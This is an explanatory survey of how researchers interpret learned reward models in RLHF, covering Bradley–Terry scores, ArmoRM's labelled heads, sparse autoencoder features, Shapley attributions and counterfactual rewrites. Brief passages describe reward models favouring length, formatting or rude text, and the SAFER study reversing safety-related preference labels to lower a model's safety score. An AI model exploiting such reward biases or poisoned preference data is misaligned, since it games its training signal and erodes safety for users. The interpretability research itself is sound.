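# What a learned reward model compares when it prefers one response to another

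## What a reward model computes when two responses are compared

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Companies that build language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, use these scores to train for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. The reward model learns from the choices of annotators, who pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. After training on tens of thousands of these choices, it can score responses that no person has judged. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

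Annotators usually record which of two responses to a prompt they prefer without giving a reason. The responses tend to differ in many attributes at once (an attribute is any describable property of a response, such as length, politeness or correctness), so the record doesn't show which of them led to the choice. The reward model's output has the same limitation. It gives one response a higher score than the other, but the score doesn't show whether the extra length, the friendlier opening or the better answer raised it. Several research groups have built methods for finding the cause, but they disagree about what would count as having found it. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing what the reward model computes.

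### From choices to scores

Much of current practice descends from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise choices, so the 33,000 prompts in the dataset yielded many times that number of comparisons. OpenAI then took a language model that could already follow instructions, removed the final layer, which normally predicts the next piece of text, and trained the network to output a single number instead. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so it makes sense to predict how often people will choose each response, not just which one they will prefer.

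The usual formula for this comes from the statistics of paired comparison, where Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers A to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input is the score gap, which is the score of response A minus the score of response B. When the gap is zero, the two responses are equally likely to be chosen. A handier form of the same assumption is that the score gap equals the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B.

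Suppose a reward model compares two responses to one prompt. Response A is longer than response B and, unlike B, uses bold headings and contains one unsupported claim. The model scores A at 2.1 and B at 0.9. The gap of 1.2 gives odds of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3 to 1, in favour of A, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 77%.

The 77% is usually read as the predicted share of annotators who would pick A. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out the assumptions behind this reading in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that every response has one fixed true score, and that each annotator perceives it with a personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better. If the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a particular bell-shaped curve, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula.

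Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss on the example pair is 0.26 if the annotator chose A and 1.46 if the annotator chose B. Training pushes the two scores apart in the first case and towards each other in the second. The strength of the push on the gap equals the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected, which is 0.23 when A is chosen and 0.77 when B is chosen. So if 100 annotators judged this pair and 77 of them chose A, the 77 weak pushes to widen the gap and the 23 strong pushes to narrow it would cancel, and the gap would stay at 1.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this procedure logistic regression on reward differences.

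In practice, preference datasets don't have a hundred annotators judging each pair. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical response is compared with just one other response, once. The network can score it sensibly only by applying what it learned from similar responses. Most of A's score of 2.1 therefore reflects how responses with similar properties did in other comparisons, which is why we can hope to explain the score by the response's attributes.

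Adding 5 to both scores gives A 7.1 and B 5.9. The gap is still 1.2, so the prediction is still 77% and the loss is the same. No amount of comparison data could distinguish the two sets of scores. The added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt. OpenAI had to choose a zero point by hand, and shifted the scores so that example responses written by its contractors averaged 0.

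### From scores to a trained language model

Once the reward model exists, the annotators can go home. The language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the objective as

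$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, π the language model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving.

This problem has an exact solution, in which the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution in slightly different notation. For the example pair, the odds of writing A over B grow by a factor of $e^{1.2/\beta}$, and the added 5 again cancels. The factor is 3.3 at β = 1, 11 at β = 0.5, and more than 160,000 at β = 0.1. Real training only approximates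 this solution, but the arithmetic shows how a mild preference in the scores can become a near-certainty in the language model's behaviour.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since the aim is to find the good ones. That is true when a developer generates several responses and keeps the best. Under the penalised objective, the size of the gap between scores also matters, because doubling both scores leaves A ahead of B but squares the factor.

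Much of the reinforcement learning used to train language models now relies on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but learned reward models are still used for the rest. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, trains against a ready-made reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with a penalty on length. It takes its prompts from a public preference dataset but does not use the human choices recorded there. A language model trained this way is shaped by the preferences behind someone else's reward model, so its developers cannot tell what they are rewarding by looking at their own data.

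### One response at a time, or both together

The network in the example is a scalar reward model, which scores each response separately. The comparison is a subtraction of the two scores, done outside the network. Although the model is trained on pairs, its input when it scores A doesn't include B, so A would still get 2.1 if B were replaced by any other response. If someone explains the verdict by saying that A was more thorough than B, the words "than B" describe the subtraction. Within the network, thoroughness can only affect the score each response gets in its own run.

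A pairwise judge, often a language model with suitable instructions, instead takes both responses together and picks the better one. Its choice can in principle depend on how the responses relate, for instance on whether B contradicts a figure in A. Having both responses seems to help. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, the same models' preference accuracy was up to 18% higher when they graded two responses together instead of one alone.

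One drawback of comparing responses in pairs is the extra computation. *PaTaRM* (2025) compares the designs by the number of runs they need to rank a set of candidates. A scalar model needs one run per candidate, so eight responses take eight runs. A judge that compares every pair needs 28, or 56 if it also sees each pair in reverse order. Using both orders is sensible because a judge may change its verdict when the two candidates swap places, as *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes for models that judge images. The same paper observes that comparing each candidate with only a few others saves computation but makes the candidate's reward depend on which others it was compared with.

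Some developers use rewards that depend on how responses compare with each other. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains language models to handle private information using a pairwise judge, which rates every pair within a group of sampled responses on a scale from −2 to +2. Those ratings supply the training reward, so explaining why a response got its reward requires referring to the rest of the group. A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so explaining its preference between two responses means explaining two individual scores, and neither has a clear explanation by itself.

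### Why a single score resists explanation

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that the absolute reward has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning and that only differences between rewards predict preferences. A reward of 2.1 therefore can't be interpreted on its own the way a probability can. If a bank's model puts a borrower's chance of default at 80%, an ordinary explanation method can report that it would have been 60% with a higher income, and both percentages are easy to understand.

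This makes it hard to attribute a score, that is, to state how much each attribute or model component contributed to it. The total to be divided for A is 2.1, or 7.1 if 5 is added to every score, and training favours neither total. OpenAI fixed the zero by convention, so that a score of 2.1 means A scores 2.1 more than the average example response. That is still a comparison, with an average in place of B.

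Traditional explanation techniques usually need an output value that can be interpreted, and a reward cannot be interpreted outside a comparison. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) therefore explain the comparison itself. They treat it as a binary classification, A wins or B wins, which those techniques can handle. Other methods explain the gap of 1.2 between the two rewards, which does not change when the same constant is added to both.

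### The model, the data and the people

"Why was A preferred?" can be a question about how the reward model scored the responses, about the preference data it was trained on, or about the values of the people who made the choices. These questions are easy to confuse because training is meant to make the model's scores reflect those people's values.

Explaining a reward model's scores means identifying what in A and B affected them, whereas preference data can be explained without a reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for response features associated with winning in seven preference datasets. In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' responses, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a 19% higher win rate at equal length. A reward model trained on those votes will therefore probably favour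 A's headings, but one would still have to check the model.

A reward model's scores need checking because the human choices it is trained on do not fully determine them. Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on identical choices with identical settings, one starting from Meta's language model Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while the Gemma-based models favored words about love and friendship. With 77,000 choices, the difference shrank early in training and then levelled off. Larger datasets, of about 100,000 choices or more, reduced it further. Some of what affects a score is clearly present before the model is trained on any human choices, but most of these tests used one-word responses,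 so the size of the effect on ordinary text is uncertain.

Inferring people's values from preference data is no more reliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from the wording. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority judgement on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those judgements were contested, and they accept that choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad response probably do reflect stable preferences.

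Suppose a researcher in the running example deletes the unsupported claim from A, changes nothing else, and finds that the score stays at 2.1. The claim does not affect the score, at least here, but this does not establish that people accept unsupported claims. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write in either a cautious or an authoritative tone, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and compared the marks with their own careful annotation of a subset. The crowdworkers missed errors, and missed more of them when the tone was authoritative. Annotators who care a great deal about accuracy may well have picked responses like A because they did not notice the false or baseless sentence. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to overlook such sentences too, and the researcher would mistake the annotators' oversight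 for their values.

### Three views of what an explanation is

Even researchers who ask only about the model's scoring want different kinds of answers. Some want to divide the score into parts, with so much of the 1.2 coming from length, so much from the headings, and perhaps a small deduction for the claim. Others trust only the effects of edits. They rewrite A without its headings, score it again, and check whether the score falls, and whether it falls far enough for B to win (a counterfactual) or not (a semifactual). A third group wants a short, readable rule, such as "the response with more formatting wins", that predicts the verdicts over thousands of pairs.

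Each view has its own weakness. Parts that add up to 1.2 need not match anything the network computes. A rewrite that removes the headings may also shorten the text or loosen its structure, and that off-target change spoils the test. A rule about length can predict very well even when the headings alone move the score, because long responses tend to have headings. Such a rule would sound right without being faithful, that is, without naming what moved the score. These disagreements rest on older ones about paired comparison itself, over whether the choices are enough to make the scores identifiable (uniquely fixed), whether preferences fit on one scale at all, and whether A would still win against a different alternative or in a different setting.

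## The view that a preference is explained by the parts of the model's score

Suppose the reward model in the running example measures three attributes of each response, multiplies each measurement by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights are 0.8 for length, 0.5 for formatting and −0.4 for unsupported claims. Response A exceeds response B by 1.0 in length, 1.2 in formatting and 0.5 in unsupported claims, in whatever units the model uses. The score gap is then

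$$0.8\times 1.0 \;+\; 0.5\times 1.2 \;-\; 0.4\times 0.5 \;=\; 0.8+0.6-0.2 \;=\; 1.2.$$

The three terms account for all of it. In general, if $a_i^A$ is the amount of attribute $i$ in A and $w_i$ is its weight,

$$r_A-r_B=\sum_i w_i\,(a_i^A-a_i^B).$$

The terms explain the preference well. Each has a size and a direction, so they show that the unsupported claim counted against A and that the model preferred A anyway. They can also be used to predict untested cases. With no difference in formatting, the gap would be 0.6 and A would still win. With the original formatting difference, B would win only if A's excess of unsupported claims rose from 0.5 to more than 3.5. Each term also corresponds to a factor that multiplies the odds of choosing A. Length raises the odds by a factor of 2.2, formatting raises them by a factor of 1.8, and the unsupported claim cuts them by about a fifth, which together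 gives the example's odds of 3.3 to 1.

Splitting the score gap by attribute works only if the model applies the same weights to both responses. If it weighted formatting at 0.5 when scoring A and at 0.3 when scoring B, part of the gap would come from the change in weight, and there is no rule for assigning that part to an attribute.

An ordinary scalar reward model already computes its score as a weighted sum, and Nadaf (2026) uses this fact in *reward-lens* to build a software library for inspecting such models. But the sum runs over thousands of internal numbers, 4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and none has a name. Researchers who favour this view try to replace those numbers with parts that a person can understand.

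### ArmoRM's nineteen labelled heads

The most direct way to get readable parts is to train them separately. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with a model called ArmoRM. Wang and colleagues froze a working Llama-3 8B reward model and added a layer with 19 outputs, or heads. Each head learned to predict one kind of rating that people or a language model had given to single responses. Five heads learned from HelpSteer, where 200 annotators in the United States had rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Another five learned from UltraFeedback, where OpenAI's GPT-4 did the rating. Five more concern computer code, three predict overall quality, and one predicts safety. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include a helpfulness rating, and Wang and colleagues kept a separate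 head for each because different judges had followed different instructions.

A second small network, the gate, sets the weights. It takes the main network's internal state at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or piece of a word) and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The gate is meant to put most of the weight on safety when a prompt invites dangerous advice, and on helpfulness when it asks a mathematics question. Because the gate's input doesn't include the response, two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. ArmoRM therefore meets the condition for an exact split.

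There is a complication over length. Wang and colleagues found that most heads gave higher scores to wordier responses, and weights that cannot be negative cannot cancel this out. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head from every other head, choosing each multiple $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. Writing $g_i$ for the gate's weights and Δ for the difference between A and B, the gap becomes

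$$R_A-R_B=\sum_i g_i\,\Delta r_i\;-\;\Big(\sum_i g_i\lambda_i\Big)\,\Delta r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

One can read the score as a list of corrected heads, with the penalty spread among them, or as a list of raw heads with one large deduction for verbosity. Both lists add up exactly to the score, but they could give quite different impressions of why a long response lost.

ArmoRM's gap must also be multiplied by a learned factor to give the log odds. Wang and colleagues started this factor at 100 when training the gate. The heads predict ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gaps are small, averaging between 0.02 and 0.10 in Nadaf's measurements. The factor multiplies every part of the gap equally, so their proportions don't change.

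Splitting the score into readable parts did not make ArmoRM less accurate. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for a standard Bradley–Terry model of the same size. A model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3.

### Whether the labels hold

That result concerns the combined score. An independent audit later tested each of the 19 heads separately, counting how often it gave the higher score to the response that people had chosen. To pass, a head had to get at least 65% of pairs right, with a clear and statistically significant difference in scores. One head passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of choices collected by Anthropic. Seventeen passed on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, and 18 passed on 799 pairs from HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer.

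The audit summarises the HH-RLHF result as one head beating chance, which is too harsh. One of the failing heads got 61% of the 800 pairs right, which would almost never happen by chance. The more serious problem is that the test measures how well each head predicts people's choices, not whether its label correctly describes the model's scoring. HH-RLHF mixes pairs where annotators chose the more helpful response with pairs where they chose the less harmful one. The helpfulness head picked the chosen response only 43% of the time, but a head that measured helpfulness perfectly might also do badly, because a refusal can be both less harmful and less helpful. There is also no reason to expect a verbosity head to predict what people like.

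A better test needs pairs that differ in one attribute. The audit drew such pairs from HelpSteer2, where people had rated each response from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes as in HelpSteer. It kept pairs that differed by at least two points on one attribute and by no more than one point on the others. The verbosity head picked the wordier response 95% of the time, and the complexity head picked the more complex response in 86% of its 35 pairs. The helpfulness, correctness and coherence heads picked the higher-rated response only 65 to 67% of the time. On the pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness, four other heads did better than the helpfulness head.

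Some of the audit's labels for the heads do not match the list of objectives that Wang and colleagues published. Engagement, relevance and depth are not in that list, and the audit has separate heads for safety and harmlessness where the list has a single safety objective. The head that passed on HH-RLHF is labelled "readability", but the only readability objective in the list comes from ratings of computer code. The counts of 1, 17 and 18 do not depend on the labels, but claims about a particular head are safest for the five HelpSteer attributes, where the two lists agree.

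Two of those five, helpfulness and correctness, had a correlation of 0.94 across 1,600 responses. When parts are this closely correlated, the credit could easily have been divided differently between them. In the running example, suppose the difference in formatting between two responses were always 1.2 times the difference in length. Weights of 1.4 for length and 0 for formatting would then give every pair the same gap as weights of 0.8 and 0.5. One model would credit everything to length and the other would split the credit between length and formatting, but both would give the same verdict on every pair. Each model's split is exact because its weights are definite, but that does not settle whether the training data favour one set of weights over the other.

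### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

Even with labelled heads, we may know that the helpfulness head raised A's score but not what in the text it responded to. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, and add that collecting ratings for many attributes is expensive. Their method finds the parts of the score without any labels.

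A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the activity of one layer of a language model. The activity is a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$, and an encoder turns it into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$. In the version Zhang and colleagues use, only the $K$ largest entries of the long list survive, and all the others become zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from what is left:

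$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}.$$

Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $\mathbf{b}$ to reduce the squared error $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2$ over a large body of text. Because only a few entries, called features, may be active at once, each one tends to specialise. Training doesn't assign meanings to the features, so someone has to look at the passages that activate each one and propose a name.

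Zhang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, using about a billion tokens of web text and only the activity at the end of each sentence, where they expected to find the meaning of the whole sentence and not of a single word. For the 8-billion-parameter model this gives 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once. To turn this into a reward model, which they call SARM, they cut off the upper half of the language model, locked the encoder in place, and trained the lower half on about 80,000 preference pairs together with one weight per feature. The score is

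$$r=\sum_i w_i z_i .$$

SARM computes its score from the features, so the gap between two responses' scores is exactly the sum of each feature's weight times the difference in its activity. Each response can have 192 active features, so as many as 384 may contribute to a single gap.

On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the 4-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6, while a conventional model with about 8 billion parameters, from the team that made the preference data, scored 71.8. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with random starting values, so the features seem to contribute more than extra size.

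They also tested whether a feature could control the model's preferences. They found the feature most associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the benchmark. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed elsewhere. This shows that the feature is active mainly where it should be. The test could show little else, because the score is a weighted sum, so changing a feature's weight automatically changes the score wherever that feature is active.

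The names of the features are less reliable than the sum. Zhang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o name each feature after reading passages that activated it. GPT-4o described feature 13950 as derogatory, offensive or illegal content, but the sample passages include a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. The passages for feature 60427, "ethical considerations", include a stock closing line that invites further questions. If that feature raised A's score, A might have been principled or just ended politely.

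Even when a reward model's features are interpretable, its score may not be a simple sum of their contributions. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses 256 feature directions, measures how closely a response's internal state lines up with each, and passes these measurements through a small neural network with 512 hidden units. That network can learn, for instance, to reward headings only in long responses, so the gap between two responses' scores is no longer a sum of each feature's weight times the difference in that feature.

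### Inspecting a reward model that already exists

*SteerRM* (2026) points out that SARM and SparseRM both require retraining or a changed architecture. Their explanations therefore describe new models and don't help a developer who wants to know why an existing reward model preferred A. The developer can instead train an autoencoder on the existing model's activity, but the autoencoder's features only approximate that activity, and the explanation omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *IR³* (2026) reduces this problem by penalising reconstruction errors more heavily when they would affect the score.

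A 2024 study applied this method to a preference model (another name for a reward model) with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained autoencoders with 32,000 features each on six of the model's layers, and studied the 2,000 response pairs with the largest score gaps. Deleting every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they used a quick approximation to pick the 300 that seemed most important, deleted those one at a time, and rescored the responses.

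One feature was active on the phrase "I don't know". Deleting it raised the score of a response containing the phrase from 4.79 to 6.02 and did not change the other response's score. The researchers then wrote their own responses to test their understanding of the features. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Deleting four related features removed much of that increase, but removed all of it for only some phrasings. Answers with invented web addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris, and deleting the five most relevant features did not close that gap.

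The study therefore found real causes of the scores, but not all of them. Features for film titles and famous people's names failed the same tests. The model was also fairly weak, so better models may not share its crude tendencies. Another researcher objected that developers already find such tendencies by reading high-scoring responses and editing them, and that the study had not compared the two approaches. A co-author replied that edits often change several things at once, and that monitoring the features would at least show when this had happened.

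SAFER tests features in a different way, by changing the training data. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on their activity. They ranked each feature by how much its activity differed between the chosen responses and the rejected ones, in either direction. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the feature's total activity in the chosen and the rejected responses, the ranking uses the absolute value of

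$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C},$$

where the constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the top features from 1 to 5 for their relevance to safety, and 32 that received a 5 went forward. As a check, people rated 500 random features as well, and gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

Shi and colleagues then used the 32 features to find the preference pairs that seemed most important for learning safety, reversed the recorded choice in some of them, and trained new reward models. The table shows the smaller model's scores on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench when 5% of the training choices were reversed.

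| How the researchers picked the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No choices reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's own score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Picking pairs by their features lowered the safety score the most and did not lower the chat score. Removing the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest by their features instead raised the safety score to 94.2. This is good evidence that the features can be used to find the data from which the model learned about safety. It is only indirect evidence about any single verdict, since nobody tested whether deleting a feature changes a score.

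SAFER's top feature also shows that a plausible name can be very misleading. GPT-4o described the feature as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, and rated its safety relevance 5. But its $s$ was positive (0.59), which means that it was more active in the responses that annotators preferred. Safe refusals can also mention harm, so perhaps the feature tracks any mention of it. People who read the same passages could easily agree with GPT-4o's rating and be misled in the same way.

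Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in reasoning text in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They trained an autoencoder on high-reward and low-reward continuations, hoping to isolate good reasoning, but the two groups differed mostly in the form of the completion.

### Dividing the score among the words

Other methods don't use features and instead assign each token, phrase or sentence a share of the score. Many use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. To illustrate the rule with two features, suppose that length alone would add 0.8 to B's score, formatting alone would add 0.2, and the two together would add 1.4, because headings help most in a long text. If length is counted first, it gets 0.8 and formatting gets the remaining 0.6. If formatting is counted first, it gets 0.2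 and length gets 1.2. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders, so length gets 1.0 and formatting gets 0.4. When the score is a plain weighted sum, the order doesn't matter, and a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference in that feature between the two responses.

Computing these shares for a text requires a way to represent a response with parts missing. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces missing phrases or sentences with blanks and defines the value of an empty response as 0. The shares then add up to the full score, but they depend on the score's arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to every score the model gives would raise the share of each sentence in a ten-sentence response by 0.5 without changing any preference. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses masked tokens as its baseline. Its worked example has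 three words, which makes eight versions to score, and each further token doubles that number.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines a token's influence as the change in score when a padding token, which carries almost no meaning, replaces it. Instead of rescoring the text for each token, the paper estimates all the influences at once from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. Replacing a token is not a tiny change, so the estimates can be inaccurate. The paper applies the method to models that grade steps of reasoning, not to preferences between two responses.

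All three methods compare a response with a damaged copy of itself. B is the obvious baseline for explaining why A beat B, but the words of two separately written responses do not correspond one to one. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, 2022) applies Shapley values directly to the comparison, for data such as tennis match results, and does not assume that the results come from a single ranking. Hu found this more informative than computing Shapley values for a fitted score.

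*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) objects that Shapley values suit text badly, because the players in the original theory have no order, whereas swapping two sentences usually changes what a response means. Cao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by keeping the remaining pieces in their original positions when they remove others. But the reward model then has to score text with many gaps, unlike anything in its training data, and those scores may be a poor guide to how it evaluates A.

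Developers mostly judge these methods by whether they improve language model training, but a method can speed up training without its shares being faithful. Wu and colleagues report a gain of 11.5 percentage points on a mathematics competition benchmark compared with rewarding only correct final answers, though their method also adds the step grades. The version that worked best ignored whether a token had raised or lowered the score, which would be an odd choice for an explanation. Cao and colleagues prove that their shares leave the best possible language model unchanged, but the same would hold for any shares that add up to the full score, including absurd ones.

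### Shares of a score and causes of a score

Nadaf tested whether a part with a large share also has a large effect. The score of a Llama-based reward model is the sum of contributions from 64 components, two in each of 32 layers, plus small terms for the input and a constant. Nadaf computed each component's contribution, then replaced the component's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the other response and measured how far the score moved. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork, a widely used reward model, and −0.03 in ArmoRM. For one Skywork pair, a component in the last layer contributed 5.6 to the gap between the two scores, more than any other, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing a component in the first layer moved the score by 30.

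These figures rest on three pairs per model, but there is good reason to expect the mismatch. An early component adds little to the final sum directly, but every later layer works on its output, so replacing it changes what those layers compute.

A defender of the view can fairly answer that, inside the network, this doesn't apply to ArmoRM's heads or SARM's features, because only the final sum comes after them. Deleting a SARM feature changes the score by exactly its weight times its activity, so the feature's share of the score equals its effect on the score. But a developer usually wants to know about the text, such as how A's score would change without the headings. The 0.6 credited to formatting is the answer only if removing the headings leaves the other two measurements unchanged. Removing the headings also makes A a little shorter and may make the unsupported claim easier or harder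 to spot, so the score could fall by more or less than 0.6.

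## The view that only controlled edits show what a reward model responds to

Some researchers trust only the effects of edits because an attribute of a response usually varies along with others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical dataset in which the most negative responses also have the most typos. The difference in average score between positive and negative responses would then include the penalty for typos. That difference could be large even if the reward model ignored sentiment completely, and more data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

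An edit changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, so the change in score must come from the edit. The method needs only scores, so it also works on a reward model whose internals are secret. The hard part is making the edit. A short program can delete headings, but it can't make a response less polite or less clear. For changes like these, researchers ask a language model for a counterfactual rewrite, which is meant to differ from the original in only one attribute.

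### Edits that flip a preference

Jiang and colleagues use rewrites to explain individual comparisons. They give GPT-4o the prompt, the two responses and their scores. GPT-4o first lists the words in a response that bear on each of 15 attributes, then rewrites the response once per attribute, keeping the changes close to the listed words. It makes the winning response worse on that attribute and the losing response better, which gives 30 new texts for each comparison. The attributes are avoiding an answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence, complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness, informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (whether the text touches on private matters) and verbosity.

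Write A′ for a rewrite of the winner A, and B′ for a rewrite of the loser B. A rewrite is a counterfactual if it flips the preference:

$$r(A')<r(B)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(B')>r(A).$$

A rewrite that reverses the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and it supports a statement such as "A would have lost if it had been vaguer". A rewrite that leaves the preference unchanged is a semifactual, and it supports a statement such as "A would have won even if it had been ruder".

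Jiang and colleagues tried this on 150 comparisons each from HelpSteer2, the helpful half of HH-RLHF, and the harmless half. They tested three small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. Two, v1 and v2, have 0.4 billion parameters and differ only in their training data, and the third, pythia, has 1.4 billion. The baselines were Polyjuice, an older rewriting program based on GPT-2, and GPT-4o instructed to change the text at random. The table shows how often at least one of 15 rewrites flipped the preference.

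| Dataset | Rewrites | Winner edited | Loser edited | Flips found for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | By attribute | 76% | 85% | 69% |
| | Random | 64% | 38% | 22% |
| | Polyjuice | 74% | 40% | 26% |
| Helpful | By attribute | 81% | 98% | 80% |
| | Random | 84% | 23% | 21% |
| | Polyjuice | 97% | 14% | 13% |
| HelpSteer2 | By attribute | 83% | 39% | 33% |
| | Random | 86% | 5% | 4% |

Rewriting by attribute also found semifactuals (edits that leave the preference unchanged) for both responses in 74 to 90% of comparisons, so it usually gave examples of edits that flip the preference and edits that don't. Its advantage in finding flips comes almost entirely from edits to the losing response, because random changes seldom improve a bad answer, while almost any change can spoil a good one.

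To compare attributes, Jiang and colleagues drew 500 comparisons from each dataset, kept those on which the three models agreed, and counted how often rewriting each attribute flipped the preference. On the harmless data, v2's preference flipped most often when the winning response was rewritten to be more harmful, to answer a question it had avoided, to touch on private matters or to be less neutral. The attributes ranked differently for the other two models. Only v2 had been trained on the harmless dataset, so the method detected a difference that should exist.

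The rewrites also unexpectedly showed that reward models sometimes preferred a rude response to the original. When a response avoided a harmful question by asking something like "What do you mean?", GPT-4o often made it less appropriate by inserting "the hell". Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such cases and compared each rude version with its original. The pythia model preferred the rude version 75% of the time, v1 51% and v2 56%. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters still preferred it 30% and 15% of the time.

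### What a flip depends on

Suppose a rewrite lowers response A's score from 2.1 to 1.1. If response B scores 0.9, A still wins and the rewrite is a semifactual. If B scores 1.6, the preference flips and the rewrite is a counterfactual. A's score drops by the same amount in both cases, but the original margin is 1.2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Whether a preference flips therefore depends on the margin as well as the attribute, so a reward model with narrow margins will look sensitive to almost any attribute.

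The choice of data also affects the margin. Jiang and colleagues kept only those HelpSteer2 pairs in which one response had higher ratings on every attribute. Such pairs probably have wide gaps, which would help explain why so few rewrites there made the losing response win. The size of the edit matters too. When GPT-4o no longer had to stay close to the listed words, the share of helpful comparisons with a semifactual for both responses fell from 74% to 13%. In the other 87%, all 15 rewrites of at least one response flipped the preference, which hardly narrows down the cause.

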